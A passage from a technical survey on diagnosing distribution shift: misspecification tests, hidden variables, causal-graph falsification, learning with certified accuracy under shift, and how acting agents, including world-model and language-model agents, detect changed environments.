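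Suppose a model class contains only two predictors. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01 in any population. The second is exactly right for 96% of source cases and off by 0.49 for the other 4%, so its mean squared error on the source is 0.0096. Least squares therefore chooses the second. If the target consists entirely of cases like those 4%, the chosen predictor's error rises 25-fold to 0.24, although P(Y|X) has not changed. Anyone who saw the new labels could easily mistake this for a concept shift.

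Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids the problem without using target data. It compares each predictor with each other predictor only on inputs where the two differ by at least a set threshold, and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case excess loss. In the example, with a threshold of 0.3, only the 4% of cases count, and the method chooses the even predictor. The method depends on the class containing a predictor that is nearly right everywhere.

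### Reweighting as a test of the model

*Models as Approximations* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses this sensitivity to the inputs to define "well-specified". A quantity computed by fitting a model, such as a slope, is well-specified for a given P(Y|X) if it has the same value for every distribution of inputs that allows a fit. The slope of a line meets this condition exactly when the average of Y is a linear function of X, even if the noise is larger at some inputs than at others. Whether a quantity is well-specified depends on both the model and the relation between X and Y, so a line's slope is well-specified for y = 2x but not for y = x².

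Reweighting cases by any function of their inputs leaves a well-specified quantity unchanged. Such weights change P(X) but not P(Y|X), and a well-specified quantity does not depend on P(X).

The proposition gives a test that needs no data from the target. One computes the quantity under two sets of weights and checks whether the difference exceeds sampling error, estimated by refitting the model to random redraws of the data (the bootstrap). In the x² example, equal weights give a slope of 1 and weights of 2x give 1.2, so the old data alone show that a straight line is the wrong model.

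Buja and colleagues applied the idea to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. They moved a bell-shaped window of weights along each input and refitted a linear regression at each position. The coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high. The same regression could therefore give a coefficient of the opposite sign in a city with a different mix of tracts, even if the underlying relation were identical. Buja and colleagues consider misspecification nearly universal and are more interested in its kind than in whether it exists.

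Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, take the weights from the target instead. Their test has four steps:

1. Estimate the ratio of target to source density at each input, using the old and new inputs.
2. Fit a linear model to the old labelled cases with equal weights.
3. Fit it again with each old case weighted by the density ratio.
4. Test whether the two sets of coefficients differ by more than sampling error.

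The test compares an ordinary fit to the source data with one reweighted to match the target inputs. It assumes covariate shift and that source and target cover the same inputs. Both fits use only old labels, so a real difference between them shows that the model is wrong for the source, even if P(Y|X) has since changed. The covariate shift assumption matters when the fits agree. If it holds, the reweighted fit is the best one for the target, so the old model can be used there too. If P(Y|X) has changed, agreement does not show that the old model suits the target.

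Agreement does not show that the model is correct either, as Kato and Kawarazaki point out. The curve y = x² crosses the line y = x − 0.17 at about x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. If nearly all the new inputs were close to those two values, half near each, the best line would hardly move and the model would pass the test.

The test's formula for sampling error in the weighted fit holds only if the noise is smaller where new inputs are relatively more common, which the set-up does not ensure. Buja and colleagues use a bootstrap, which does not need this condition.

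If a system also has labels for the new data, it can compare three fits. The table gives the slopes when the old inputs are uniform and the new ones have density 2x.

| Relation before | Relation after | Old cases | Old cases, reweighted | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | y = x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = x² | y = x² | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| y = x | y = 1.2x | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| y = x² | y = 1.5x² | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

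A difference between the unweighted and reweighted fits to old cases shows that a line is the wrong model, while a difference between the reweighted fit and the fit to new cases shows that the relation has changed. Without the reweighted fit, the system would find that the slope had risen from 1 to 1.2 whether the line was inadequate or the relation had changed. It could attribute the rise to the model only by assuming covariate shift.

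A system that receives new inputs without labels can detect that its model has the wrong form, but not that P(Y|X) has changed. Even with labels, detecting such a change requires old cases that resemble the new ones.

A model of the wrong form can also make an irrelevant input's effect seem to change. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, consider inputs S that affect the outcome in the same way everywhere and inputs V that do not affect it at all. Suppose Y = S + S², where S has a standard normal distribution, and an analyst fits a linear model in S and V. At one hospital, V equals S² plus noise of variance 2, so V stands in for the missing square and gets a coefficient of 0.5. At another hospital, V is unrelated to S and its coefficient is 0. Someone comparing the two fits would wrongly conclude that V affects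 the outcome at the first hospital but not the second. In this way, a regression of the wrong form can leave no set of features invariant, as mentioned earlier.

Kuang and colleagues reweight the training cases so that the inputs become uncorrelated, and fit the regression with those weights. The basic method removes only correlations between the inputs themselves. S and V are already uncorrelated in the example, so the analyst would have to include powers such as S² in the reweighting, which the method allows.

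### A variable the model does not have

The method of Kuang and colleagues assumes that the data include every stable cause of the outcome. Suppose instead that Y depends on a hidden variable U. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 otherwise. If U = 1 in half of all cases, then

$$P(Y=1)=0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5$$

If the share with U = 1 rises to 0.8, P(Y = 1) rises to 0.74. When the model's recorded inputs are independent of U, their distribution stays the same while the chance of Y = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.74 at every input, which is a pure concept shift. For a model that includes U, the same change is a covariate shift, because P(U) has changed and P(Y|U) has not.

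The name of the shift therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Barboza and colleagues separate latent drift, which starts in variables the learner cannot observe, from observable drift. By their definitions, the change in U is exogenous and leaves the mechanism of Y intact. Someone who did not know about U would find that the distribution of Y given all its known causes had changed, and would call the drift endogenous. The relation is stable when U is taken into account, as it is with a state's policies in the example from Reddy and colleagues, but nobody can see this stability in data that lack U.

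Reweighting does not reveal the missing variable. Suppose a table lists how often Y = 1 for each value of X. With enough old data the table is exactly right, and reweighting by X does not change it. The table therefore passes every test of the kind that exposed the straight line, even though it fails when U shifts.

Whether a model without U is inadequate is debatable. Buja and colleagues hold that for describing associations there is no "omitted variables bias", only regressions with more or fewer inputs, some more useful than others. On this view, 0.5 and 0.74 are right answers to different questions. The view is consistent, but it does not help a system decide what to do after the shift. If the system concludes that Y has a new mechanism, it will learn 0.74 and be wrong again when the distribution of U changes back. If it learns about U and can measure how common U = 1 is, it can use P(Y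 = 1) = 0.1 + 0.8P(U = 1), and will predict 0.34 when the share with U = 1 falls to 0.3. An agent that assigns probabilities to a list of possible shifts will not reach this answer if nothing on the list involves U.

### Mechanisms that seem to shift together

Data from several environments can point to U if U affects more than one recorded variable. Suppose a second outcome, Z, has probability 0.7 when U = 1 and 0.2 otherwise. As the share with U = 1 goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8, the rate of Y goes from 34% to 50% to 74%, and the rate of Z from 35% to 45% to 60%. If Y and Z had separate mechanisms that changed independently, their rates would rise and fall together only by coincidence, which becomes less likely with each additional environment.

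*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses joint changes of this kind to distinguish a hidden common cause from selection. It assumes that true mechanisms change rarely and independently. An observed mechanism describes a variable given only its recorded causes and only in the recorded sample, so it can also change because of something hidden. The paper proves that when nothing changes except one hidden variable, barring exact coincidences, a common cause alters the observed mechanisms of its direct effects, while selection alters those of every variable that directly or indirectly influences who is selected.

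At the clinic, the risk factor affects the illness and the illness affects the symptom. Suppose again that people with the symptom become three times as likely to attend. Among recorded patients, the share with the risk factor rises from 33% to 36%. The rate of illness rises from 20% to 32% among those with the risk factor and from 5% to 9% among those without it. The symptom also becomes more common among the ill and the well, so all three observed mechanisms have changed. If instead unrecorded air pollution had made both the illness and the symptom more common, the share with the risk factor would have stayed at 33%.

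Their algorithm, STRUBI, starts from a causal graph and tests each variable's mechanism for changes between every pair of environments. It groups variables whose changes coincide more often than expected by chance. It then divides the number of variables in the group by the total number of variables in the group and among their recorded direct and indirect causes, counting each variable once. If the ratio is 0.6 or more, the algorithm attributes the shared changes to selection, and if it is lower, to a hidden common cause. This can go wrong in a graph as small as the clinic's, where pollution alters two of the three variables. The ratio is 0.67, so the algorithm would wrongly diagnose selection.

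Nanavati and colleagues tested STRUBI on measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in immune cells. In one run, they deleted a protein called PKC from the data to create a hidden common cause. In another, they created selection by keeping only the samples with high PKC before deleting it. STRUBI diagnosed both cases correctly. It found three of PKC's four direct effects in the first run and six of PKC's eight direct and indirect causes in the second. Because the researchers hid the variable themselves, the results are evidence that a hidden variable produces the expected pattern, but they don't rule out other causes of that pattern. For example, if a hospital replaced its scanner and its laboratory equipment in the same month, two mechanisms would really change at once, even though no variable was missing from the patients' records.

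A similar pattern can appear between a treatment and its outcome. In the earlier example, where doctors treat severe cases more often, a hospital with more severe cases treats a larger share of its patients, and a smaller share of those treated recover. If severity isn't recorded, the treatment seems to work less well in hospitals that use it more.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, build a test on this. In each environment, they fit one model of who receives the treatment and another of the outcome, then check whether the two models' coefficients vary together across environments. To estimate how much the coefficients would vary together by chance, they refit the models to resampled data and shuffle the treatment coefficients among the environments.

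The coefficients should be independent if no hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome, the two mechanisms vary independently, and both models have the right form. The theorem also requires a clearly defined treatment that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving. Karlsson and Krijthe stress that rejecting independence does not show which of these conditions is false. For example, doctors might prescribe a drug more often at hospitals where it works better, which would make the coefficients vary together even without a hidden variable.

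The test's results also depend on the form of the models. In one simulation, the true relations were quadratic and there was no hidden confounder. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines, the false alarm rate exceeded the intended 5%. The rate stayed below 5% with quadratic or more flexible models, but extra flexibility made real confounders harder to detect. Fitting a straight line to a curve can therefore produce false evidence of a missing variable, just as it can produce false evidence of a concept shift. The test also has no power to detect a hidden confounder if the confounder's distribution and the way doctors assign treatment are the same in every environment.

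### Evidence against a causal graph

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent given others, and data from a single environment may be enough to check this. If a risk factor affects a symptom only through an illness, ill patients should show the symptom equally often with and without the risk factor. If 90% of ill patients with the risk factor show the symptom but 75% of those without the risk factor do, the graph may lack an arrow from the risk factor to the symptom, or a hidden common cause of the two. The graph may also be right but the records too coarse, if the risk factor makes the illness more severe and the clinic records only whether someone is ill.

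A model may also fail a check because the check relies on a poor estimate. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) includes a check that learns a graph from data and rejects the proposed one unless both imply the same independences. In simulations, this check rejected almost every graph, including the true one.

Their own tests need only one extreme event, together with ordinary data to show what is normal. They score a value x by how rare it is:

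$$S(x)=-\log P(\text{a value at least as extreme as } x)$$

The tests use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph has an arrow from a database's delay to a website's delay. The database has a delay so long that it occurs one time in 10, and the website has one so long that it occurs one time in 10,000. If the website was responding to the database in the usual way, an increase in rarity this large would typically have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so the event is strong evidence against the graph.

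But the website's own mechanism may have failed. The tests exclude any variable whose mechanism the event disrupted, so the user has to know which variables those are, or at least how many there could be. If the user knows only that at most one mechanism failed, the procedure leaves out each variable in turn and keeps the largest p-value. Without the website, only the database's mild delay remains, with a p-value of 0.1, so the procedure does not reject the graph. With just these two variables, the user cannot tell whether the website broke or the graph is wrong.

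Larger graphs have more variables left to check. If the graph is right, the scores of the L remaining variables, each computed given its causes, are independent draws from a standard exponential distribution. If they add up to s, the p-value is

$$p=e^{-s}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{s^l}{l!}$$

Another version uses only the highest score instead of the sum. The sum is better at detecting several moderate errors in a graph, and the maximum is better at detecting one large error. For example, three scores of 2.5 give a p-value of 0.02 from the sum and 0.23 from the maximum, while scores of 5, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.06 from the sum and 0.02 from the maximum. Both versions can detect a graph that shows a disturbed variable as having no causes, undisturbed causes, or its own effects as causes, but they may miss other errors.

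Orchard and colleagues tried the tests on PetShop, a dataset of faults in an application made of many small services. Engineers often assume they can get the causal graph by reversing the map of which service calls which. Under heavy traffic, the tests rejected that graph for nearly every fault, although a separate test found it better than random. On measurements of light from a laboratory apparatus, where the proposed graph should be accurate, the tests rejected it no more often than their false alarm rate. For both datasets, the researchers used versions of the tests that assume the true graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. The PetShop rejections might therefore be due to loops in the application rather than a wrong map.

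### Certifying accuracy without a diagnosis

A system may not need to know what changed if it can establish that its predictions will still be accurate. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. It works with a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all rules of the form "ill if the reading exceeds t". The learner either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must have two properties, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

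- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier is wrong for at most a share ε of target cases.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

In the basic version, the guarantee holds however the inputs have changed, as long as some rule in the class is right for every case in both source and target.

Soundness also determines when the learner must reject. Suppose two rules in the class both fit the source perfectly but disagree on more than 2ε of the target inputs. Any classifier is then wrong on more than ε of the target under at least one of the rules, and the data do not show which rule is true. The learner must therefore reject with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the inputs change without creating such a disagreement, the learner may reject but does not have to.

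Suppose the highest reading of any well patient in the source data is 0.50 and the lowest of any ill patient is 0.52. Every threshold in between fits these readings. If 1% of new patients have readings in that gap, the error is at most 1% whichever of these thresholds is right. With a permitted error of 5%, the learner can therefore accept, even if most of the new readings are above 0.8, a change that any test comparing old and new inputs would detect. It should reject if 30% of new patients fall in the gap.

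With many inputs, the region where the rules disagree can be very hard to find. Another method of Klivans and colleagues compares the moments of the old and new cases, which are averages of products of the inputs, up to some degree. The learner rejects if the moments differ too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old cases and classifies by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same in the old and new cases when enough moments match. The method suits classes whose rules each lie between two polynomials that are close together on average, such as small decision trees.

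A broader class is less likely to be misspecified, but more of its rules will fit the source, so the learner has to reject more often or see more data. Klivans and colleagues study monotone rules, under which adding a symptom can never change a diagnosis from ill to well. They prove that with d yes-or-no inputs, where d is large, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from the source or the target. At 500 inputs, that is more than a million examples.

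*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates such learners to tests for a change in the input distribution. A learner can be given the source inputs with every label set to 1. If it rejects, the target inputs almost certainly have a different distribution from the source inputs. If it accepts, then under the paper's error benchmark, the functions in the class have nearly the same averages in source and target.

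When no rule in the class is always right, the guarantee depends on a quantity called λ, the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule f achieves:

$$\lambda=\min_{f}\big[\text{error}_{\text{source}}(f)+\text{error}_{\text{target}}(f)\big]$$

The moment-matching learner then guarantees a target error of at most 32λ + ε. A high λ may mean that the class was always inadequate, or that P(Y|X) has changed so much that no single rule suits both source and target. The bound does not distinguish between these cases. Source labels show how well the class fits the source, but measuring the rest of λ requires target labels.

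*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression, using a benchmark that combines λ and the lowest source error in the class. For lines fitted to y = x², the lowest source error is 0.006 and λ is 0.010. Both are small, so the benchmark is compatible with low target error, even though a specification test with enough data would reject the line.

The guarantee is useless when the inputs stay the same but the labels change. Klivans and colleagues consider a target in which every label is flipped. Completeness requires the learner to accept, and λ is 1 because any rule that classifies a case correctly in the source misclassifies it in the target. They use this example, which they call contrived, to prove that no learner can avoid an error that grows in proportion to λ.

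The hidden variable U causes the same problem in a less contrived way. When the share with U = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the recorded inputs do not change, so the learner has to accept. Every rule is wrong for half of the source cases and at least 26% of the target cases, so λ is 0.76. The bound of 32λ is then about 24, and the 2λ that a slower method achieves is 1.52. Both are above 1, so the learner accepts without ruling out any error rate.

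## What an agent that acts can find out about a shift

The monitors and learners described so far use whatever data arrive. An agent that acts can also create data, which gives it evidence that passive observation cannot provide. For example, a doctor cannot tell from symptom records alone whether an illness causes a symptom or the symptom causes the illness. When given the wrong causal direction, the attribution method described earlier traced the shift to a mechanism that did not exist. The doctor could find out by giving a random half of the patients a drug that suppresses the symptom. If the illness is then equally common in both halves, the symptom does not cause it.

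Experiments cannot always show what has shifted. In the earlier example of a treatment that doctors give more often to severe cases, the doctors could remove the effect of their preferences by treating a randomly chosen half of patients. But the share of treated patients who recover would still rise if severe cases became rarer. If the doctors did not record severity, they could not tell from this rise whether the treatment or the patients had changed.

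### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure adaptation by regret, which is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes). For each intervention σ in a set Σ, the agent has a policy π_σ, and its regret must not exceed δ:

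$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

Here U is the utility and π*_σ is the best policy after the intervention. Someone who has all these policies can calculate a causal graph and an estimate P′ of each mechanism, with

$$\big|P'(v_i|pa_i)-P(v_i|pa_i)\big|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for an agent without regret and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret after any such intervention. "Learned" here means that the agent's policies contain the information, and the agent need not store a causal graph or reason with one.

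The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one answer to another. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly calling a patient ill or well. As before, 20% of people with a risk factor are ill, as are 5% of people without it, but the observer studying the agent doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent that everyone will receive the risk factor with probability q, and that otherwise everyone will be made ill. Calling a patient well is then right with probability 0.8q, and calling them ill with probability 1 − 0.8q. These are equal at q = 0.625, so the best answer changes there. An observer who varies q and sees the agent switch at that value can calculate that 1/(2 × 0.625), or 80%, of people with the risk factor are well.

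If the observer instead removes the risk factor from everyone with probability q, the agent switches at q = 0.526, which implies that 95% of people without it are well. This differs from the rate among people with the risk factor, so the risk factor affects the illness. If the observer leaves the risk factor alone, the agent switches at q = 0.556, which implies that 90% of people are well overall, so a third of them must have the risk factor. The full proof works backwards in this way from the variables that determine the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

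An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If it is allowed to lose up to 0.05 points per patient, the observer can only tell that the share of well people is between 76% and 84% among those with the risk factor, and between 90% and 100% among those without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that the risk factor matters. If the allowed loss is 0.1 points, the ranges widen to 73% to 89% and 86% to 100%. They now overlap, so the observer can no longer be sure that the risk factor matters. As regret grows, weak causal links become undetectable before strong ones.

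The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The set Σ contains every local intervention on the environment's variables and every random mixture of them. A local intervention replaces each value of a variable by a fixed rule, such as giving everyone the symptom or adding one degree to every temperature.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables on which its utility depends. A diagnosis meets this condition, because it does not affect whether the patient is ill.
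- No single policy is best under every distribution.
- The environment's variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe all of them.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the utility function.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions occur only through an exact coincidence, such as when one variable affects the spread of another but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision.

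The first assumption is very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to learn less causal knowledge, but still some. They also exclude selection and the arrival of new variables, since neither is an intervention on the existing variables. So the theorem would not apply to the clinic where people with the symptom became three times as likely to attend.

### Knowing what to do after a shift and knowing that one has happened

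In the theorem, the agent receives σ as an input. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a new ward, knows that the patients there have had a certain treatment, and adjusts without trial and error. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this assumption unnatural, because real agents have to use their own senses to work out what has changed.

Richens and Everitt justify the set-up by pointing out that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. This does not show that an agent with a causal model can recognise a shift. A doctor with a perfect causal model of the clinic would know what to do if the illness had spread, and what to do if ill people had only become more willing to attend. But the clinic's records are the same in both cases,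 so even with the model the doctor cannot tell which has happened.

An agent also does not necessarily acquire a full causal model by trying out its own actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients' outcomes and blood pressure. The first gives a good outcome in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. The AI then meets patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one causal model, the treatments now work in 20% and 80% of these patients, but under another they work in 80% and 40%. Both models agree perfectly with everything seen before the other drug was introduced.

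Bellot and colleagues conclude that an outside observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose. But the AI has the same problem if those data are all its experience. It has learned what the treatments do from data in which the treatment was varied, but nobody has yet varied the blood pressure.

Most agents change the variables that matter to them, but the original theorem assumes they don't. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the theorem to such tasks in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that controls a sprinkler. The AI gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some each time it uses the sprinkler. Rain also wets the grass, and the probability of rain depends on the month.

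The workshop paper's algorithm also recovers the causal model from the agent's choices under different interventions, but the user must supply the mechanisms of the variables that the decision affects directly. In the sprinkler example, the user must already know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and the algorithm infers the probability of rain in each month. The extension covers more tasks, but the agent still knows about the interventions it responds to, so the result does not show that an agent can recognise a shift.

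A related theorem needs no shifts at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve sequences of up to n goals, each with a success rate at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show how to extract from such an agent the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

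For example, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability whose true value is 20% is off by at most 6 percentage points. This result assumes that the agent observes everything and that the environment's dynamics never change. If they did change, the agent's policy would still reflect the old dynamics until the agent learned the new ones.

### A joint belief about the state and the shift

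An agent can treat an unknown shift as part of what it is uncertain about. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* applies this idea to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In a causal POMDP, the state consists of several variables, each with its own mechanism, and a shift replaces one or more of these mechanisms. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state s and the shift σ.

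After taking action a and observing o′, it updates this belief by

$$b'(s',\sigma)=\frac{O(s',o')}{P(o'|a,b)}\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\prod_i T_i\big(v'_i\,|\,a,pa(v'_i);\sigma\big)$$

For each possible shift, the agent predicts the next state s′ using the mechanisms T_i as altered by that shift. It then discards the states for which O is 0, because they conflict with the observation. Finally, it divides the remaining probabilities by P(o′|a, b), the total probability it had given the observation, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

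Suppose a delivery rover used to succeed in 90% of its attempts to move forward on a road and now succeeds in only 60%. It considers it equally likely that the road is icy or that its motor is worn. Both explanations predict 60% on the road, so more driving there can't tell it which is right. The rover can find out by driving on grass, where the explanations predict different success rates, 90% if the road is icy and 60% if the motor is worn. Each success on grass multiplies the odds of ice by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 4. After nine successes in ten attempts, the rover would be 91% sure that the change is in the road and not in its motor.

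Going onto the grass may cost time, so the rover has to decide whether the information is worth it. Suppose that crossing the grass to finish the delivery is worth 10 units if the road is icy and 2 if the motor is worn, while returning for repairs is worth 5 and 8. If p is the probability of ice, the two plans are worth

$$10p+2(1-p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5p+8(1-p)$$

With p = 0.5, the rover's better plan is to return, which yields 6.5 units on average. If it could find out the truth first, it would pick the right plan each time and get 9 units on average. Finding out is therefore worth 2.5 units to the rover.

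Each plan's value is a straight line in p, and the rover always chooses the plan with the higher line, so the best value is a convex curve made of straight pieces. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* proves that this holds for any number of states, shifts and steps ahead. At the last step, an action's value is an average of rewards weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. For an earlier step, the proof substitutes the updated belief into the value of what follows. Each later outcome's value is multiplied by P(o′|a, b), the probability of the observation that leads to it, which cancels the division by the same probability in the belief update. This leaves another weighted average, and taking the best of finitely many such averages again gives a convex function made of linear pieces.

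The proof works because an unknown shift behaves like an unchanging part of the state that the agent cannot see. Planners for ordinary POMDPs rely on the same shape, so they can be adapted to unknown shifts. Planning still takes a lot of computation, because the number of plans to compare grows quickly with their length. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one action, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a realistic environment.

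### Shifts that match and shifts missing from the list

The same paper uses a coin to show that an agent may learn the new distribution exactly without learning what the shift was. A fair coin changes and now shows heads 75% of the time. One possible shift leaves heads unchanged and turns half of all tails into heads. Another turns every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. Both give 75%, so the agent can't tell them apart however many times it flips the coin.

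The difference doesn't matter to someone who only bets on this coin, but it does matter if the original coin changes as well. If somebody swapped the original coin for one that lands heads 80% of the time, the first shift would produce 90% heads and the second 60%. An agent that could make the swap itself could therefore find out which shift had occurred.

An incomplete list of shifts is more dangerous. Suppose an agent believes the coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 75% chance of heads, when the true figure is 95%. Each head multiplies the odds of 75% by 1.5, and each tail halves them. After 19 heads in 20 flips, the agent is 99.9% sure of the 75% figure, and further flips will tend to make it surer. If somebody now offers to pay it 5 units for each tail if it pays 1 unit for each head, it expects to gain 0.5 units per flip but will lose 0.7 on average.

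The agent's certainty means only that 75% fits much better than 50%. To find the error, the agent has to compare its prediction with how often heads come up. If the 75% figure were right, 100 flips would produce 95 or more heads about once in 8.5 million tries. Like the specification tests, this comparison tests whether the model fits the data at all, whereas the belief update only compares the listed explanations with each other.

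An alarm for surprising observations could miss the error. A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw. An agent that believes the coin lands heads 75% of the time finds heads less surprising than tails, and it now sees more heads than it expects. Its average surprise is 0.34 per flip, compared with 0.56 if its belief were true. The coin has become more predictable than the agent thinks, so an alarm that responds only to high surprise does not go off.

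The agent could also start with a longer list that includes every bias from 0% to 100%, since the causal POMDP allows a continuous range of shifts. If it gave them all equal weight at the start, after 95 heads in 100 flips it would put the chance of heads at 94%. But a coin that alternated between heads and tails would look fair, because the agent would still be assuming that flips are independent.

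### Detecting changed dynamics with a learned world model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested whether agents can detect changes that nobody has listed. Their agents use DreamerV2, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will see next. At each step it forms an internal summary z of the situation from the history h and the current image x. They raise an alarm whenever the following inequality fails:

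$$KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big]\le KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|\varnothing)\big]-KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big]$$

The left side is large when the image contradicts what the model predicted from the history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full summary with the image alone than with nothing (∅). The alarm doesn't require anyone to set a threshold, which matters because a good threshold depends on what kind of change to expect.

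They trained agents in simple grid worlds, four Atari games and four simulated physical systems, including walking robots. They then altered each environment and ran the agents for 300 episodes without retraining. The table shows some of the results. The delay is the average number of steps from the first visible sign of a change to the alarm. AUC is the same as AUROC, applied here to the left side of the inequality.

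| Environment | Change | Delay | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | Cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Walker | More friction | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Seaquest (Atari) | Gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Boxing (Atari) | One arm | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped | Less damping | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped | More damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

In unaltered environments, the method had a false alarm rate of 1% or less. An older method that compares observations with the predictions of several models had average false alarm rates of 28% in the physical simulations and 31% in the Atari games. The older method often reacted faster in the physical simulations, but its false alarms were too frequent for it to be of much use.

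The near-chance results for the quadruped show that an agent can act in a changed world without detecting the change. The agents saw only images, and a change in damping may have altered the images too little for the model to detect. Detection also depends on the quality of the world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the same rule to a different, transformer-based model, the AUC for frozen cars in Freeway fell from 0.99 to 0.68 and the delay grew to 13 steps. They link this to situations that were rare in the model's training.

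A further experiment shows that an alarm can go off for the wrong reason. In a small grid world, an agent had learned to walk from the left side, through a door, to a goal on the right. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct only if it concerned the disabled goal. The method's accuracy was 0.49. Many of its alarms concerned ordinary views of the room that the agent had never needed in training, such as the back of the door. When training started from both sides of the room, accuracy rose to 0.91. The first agent's alarms about ordinary views did reflect a mismatch between its model and the world, but the cause was a gap in the model, and the alarm alone isn't enough to tell such a gap from a change in the world.

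What an agent notices also depends on where it goes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, used grid worlds whose changes are invisible until the agent runs into them. In one, a yellow key opens a door at first, and later only a blue key does. An agent that keeps trying the yellow key soon discovers that it no longer works. In another, lava is deadly at first and later becomes safe, which opens a shortcut. Some exploration methods found the shortcut and others never did. An agent based on Dreamer never found it, though it adapted in the reverse case, where safe lava became harmful.

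Ordinary behaviour tends to reveal changes that make the agent's current plan fail, but not changes that make a better plan possible. For example, to discover that lava has become safe, the agent must do something that its model predicts will be fatal.

### Language-model agents

The difference between watching and acting also matters for agents built on language models. Song and Cai (2027) point out in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that a model trained on records of past actions may learn the wrong effects if a hidden cause influenced both the action and the outcome. When they increased the strength of such a cause from 0 to 1 in a simulation, the squared error of a model trained on observations rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

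The paper's own system, CausalCompose, splits an agent's environment into parts, such as payment and delivery in a shop. It records which actions in one part lead to changes in another and builds a causal graph from these records. Before each action, it checks the preconditions and likely effects, and afterwards it compares the result with the prediction. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in two parts of τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

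| World model | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Trained on sequences of events | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The agent given the true causal structure did worse than CausalCompose on all three, so the quality of the graph cannot explain the whole gain. Presentation made a large difference on τ-bench, where highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing the graph.

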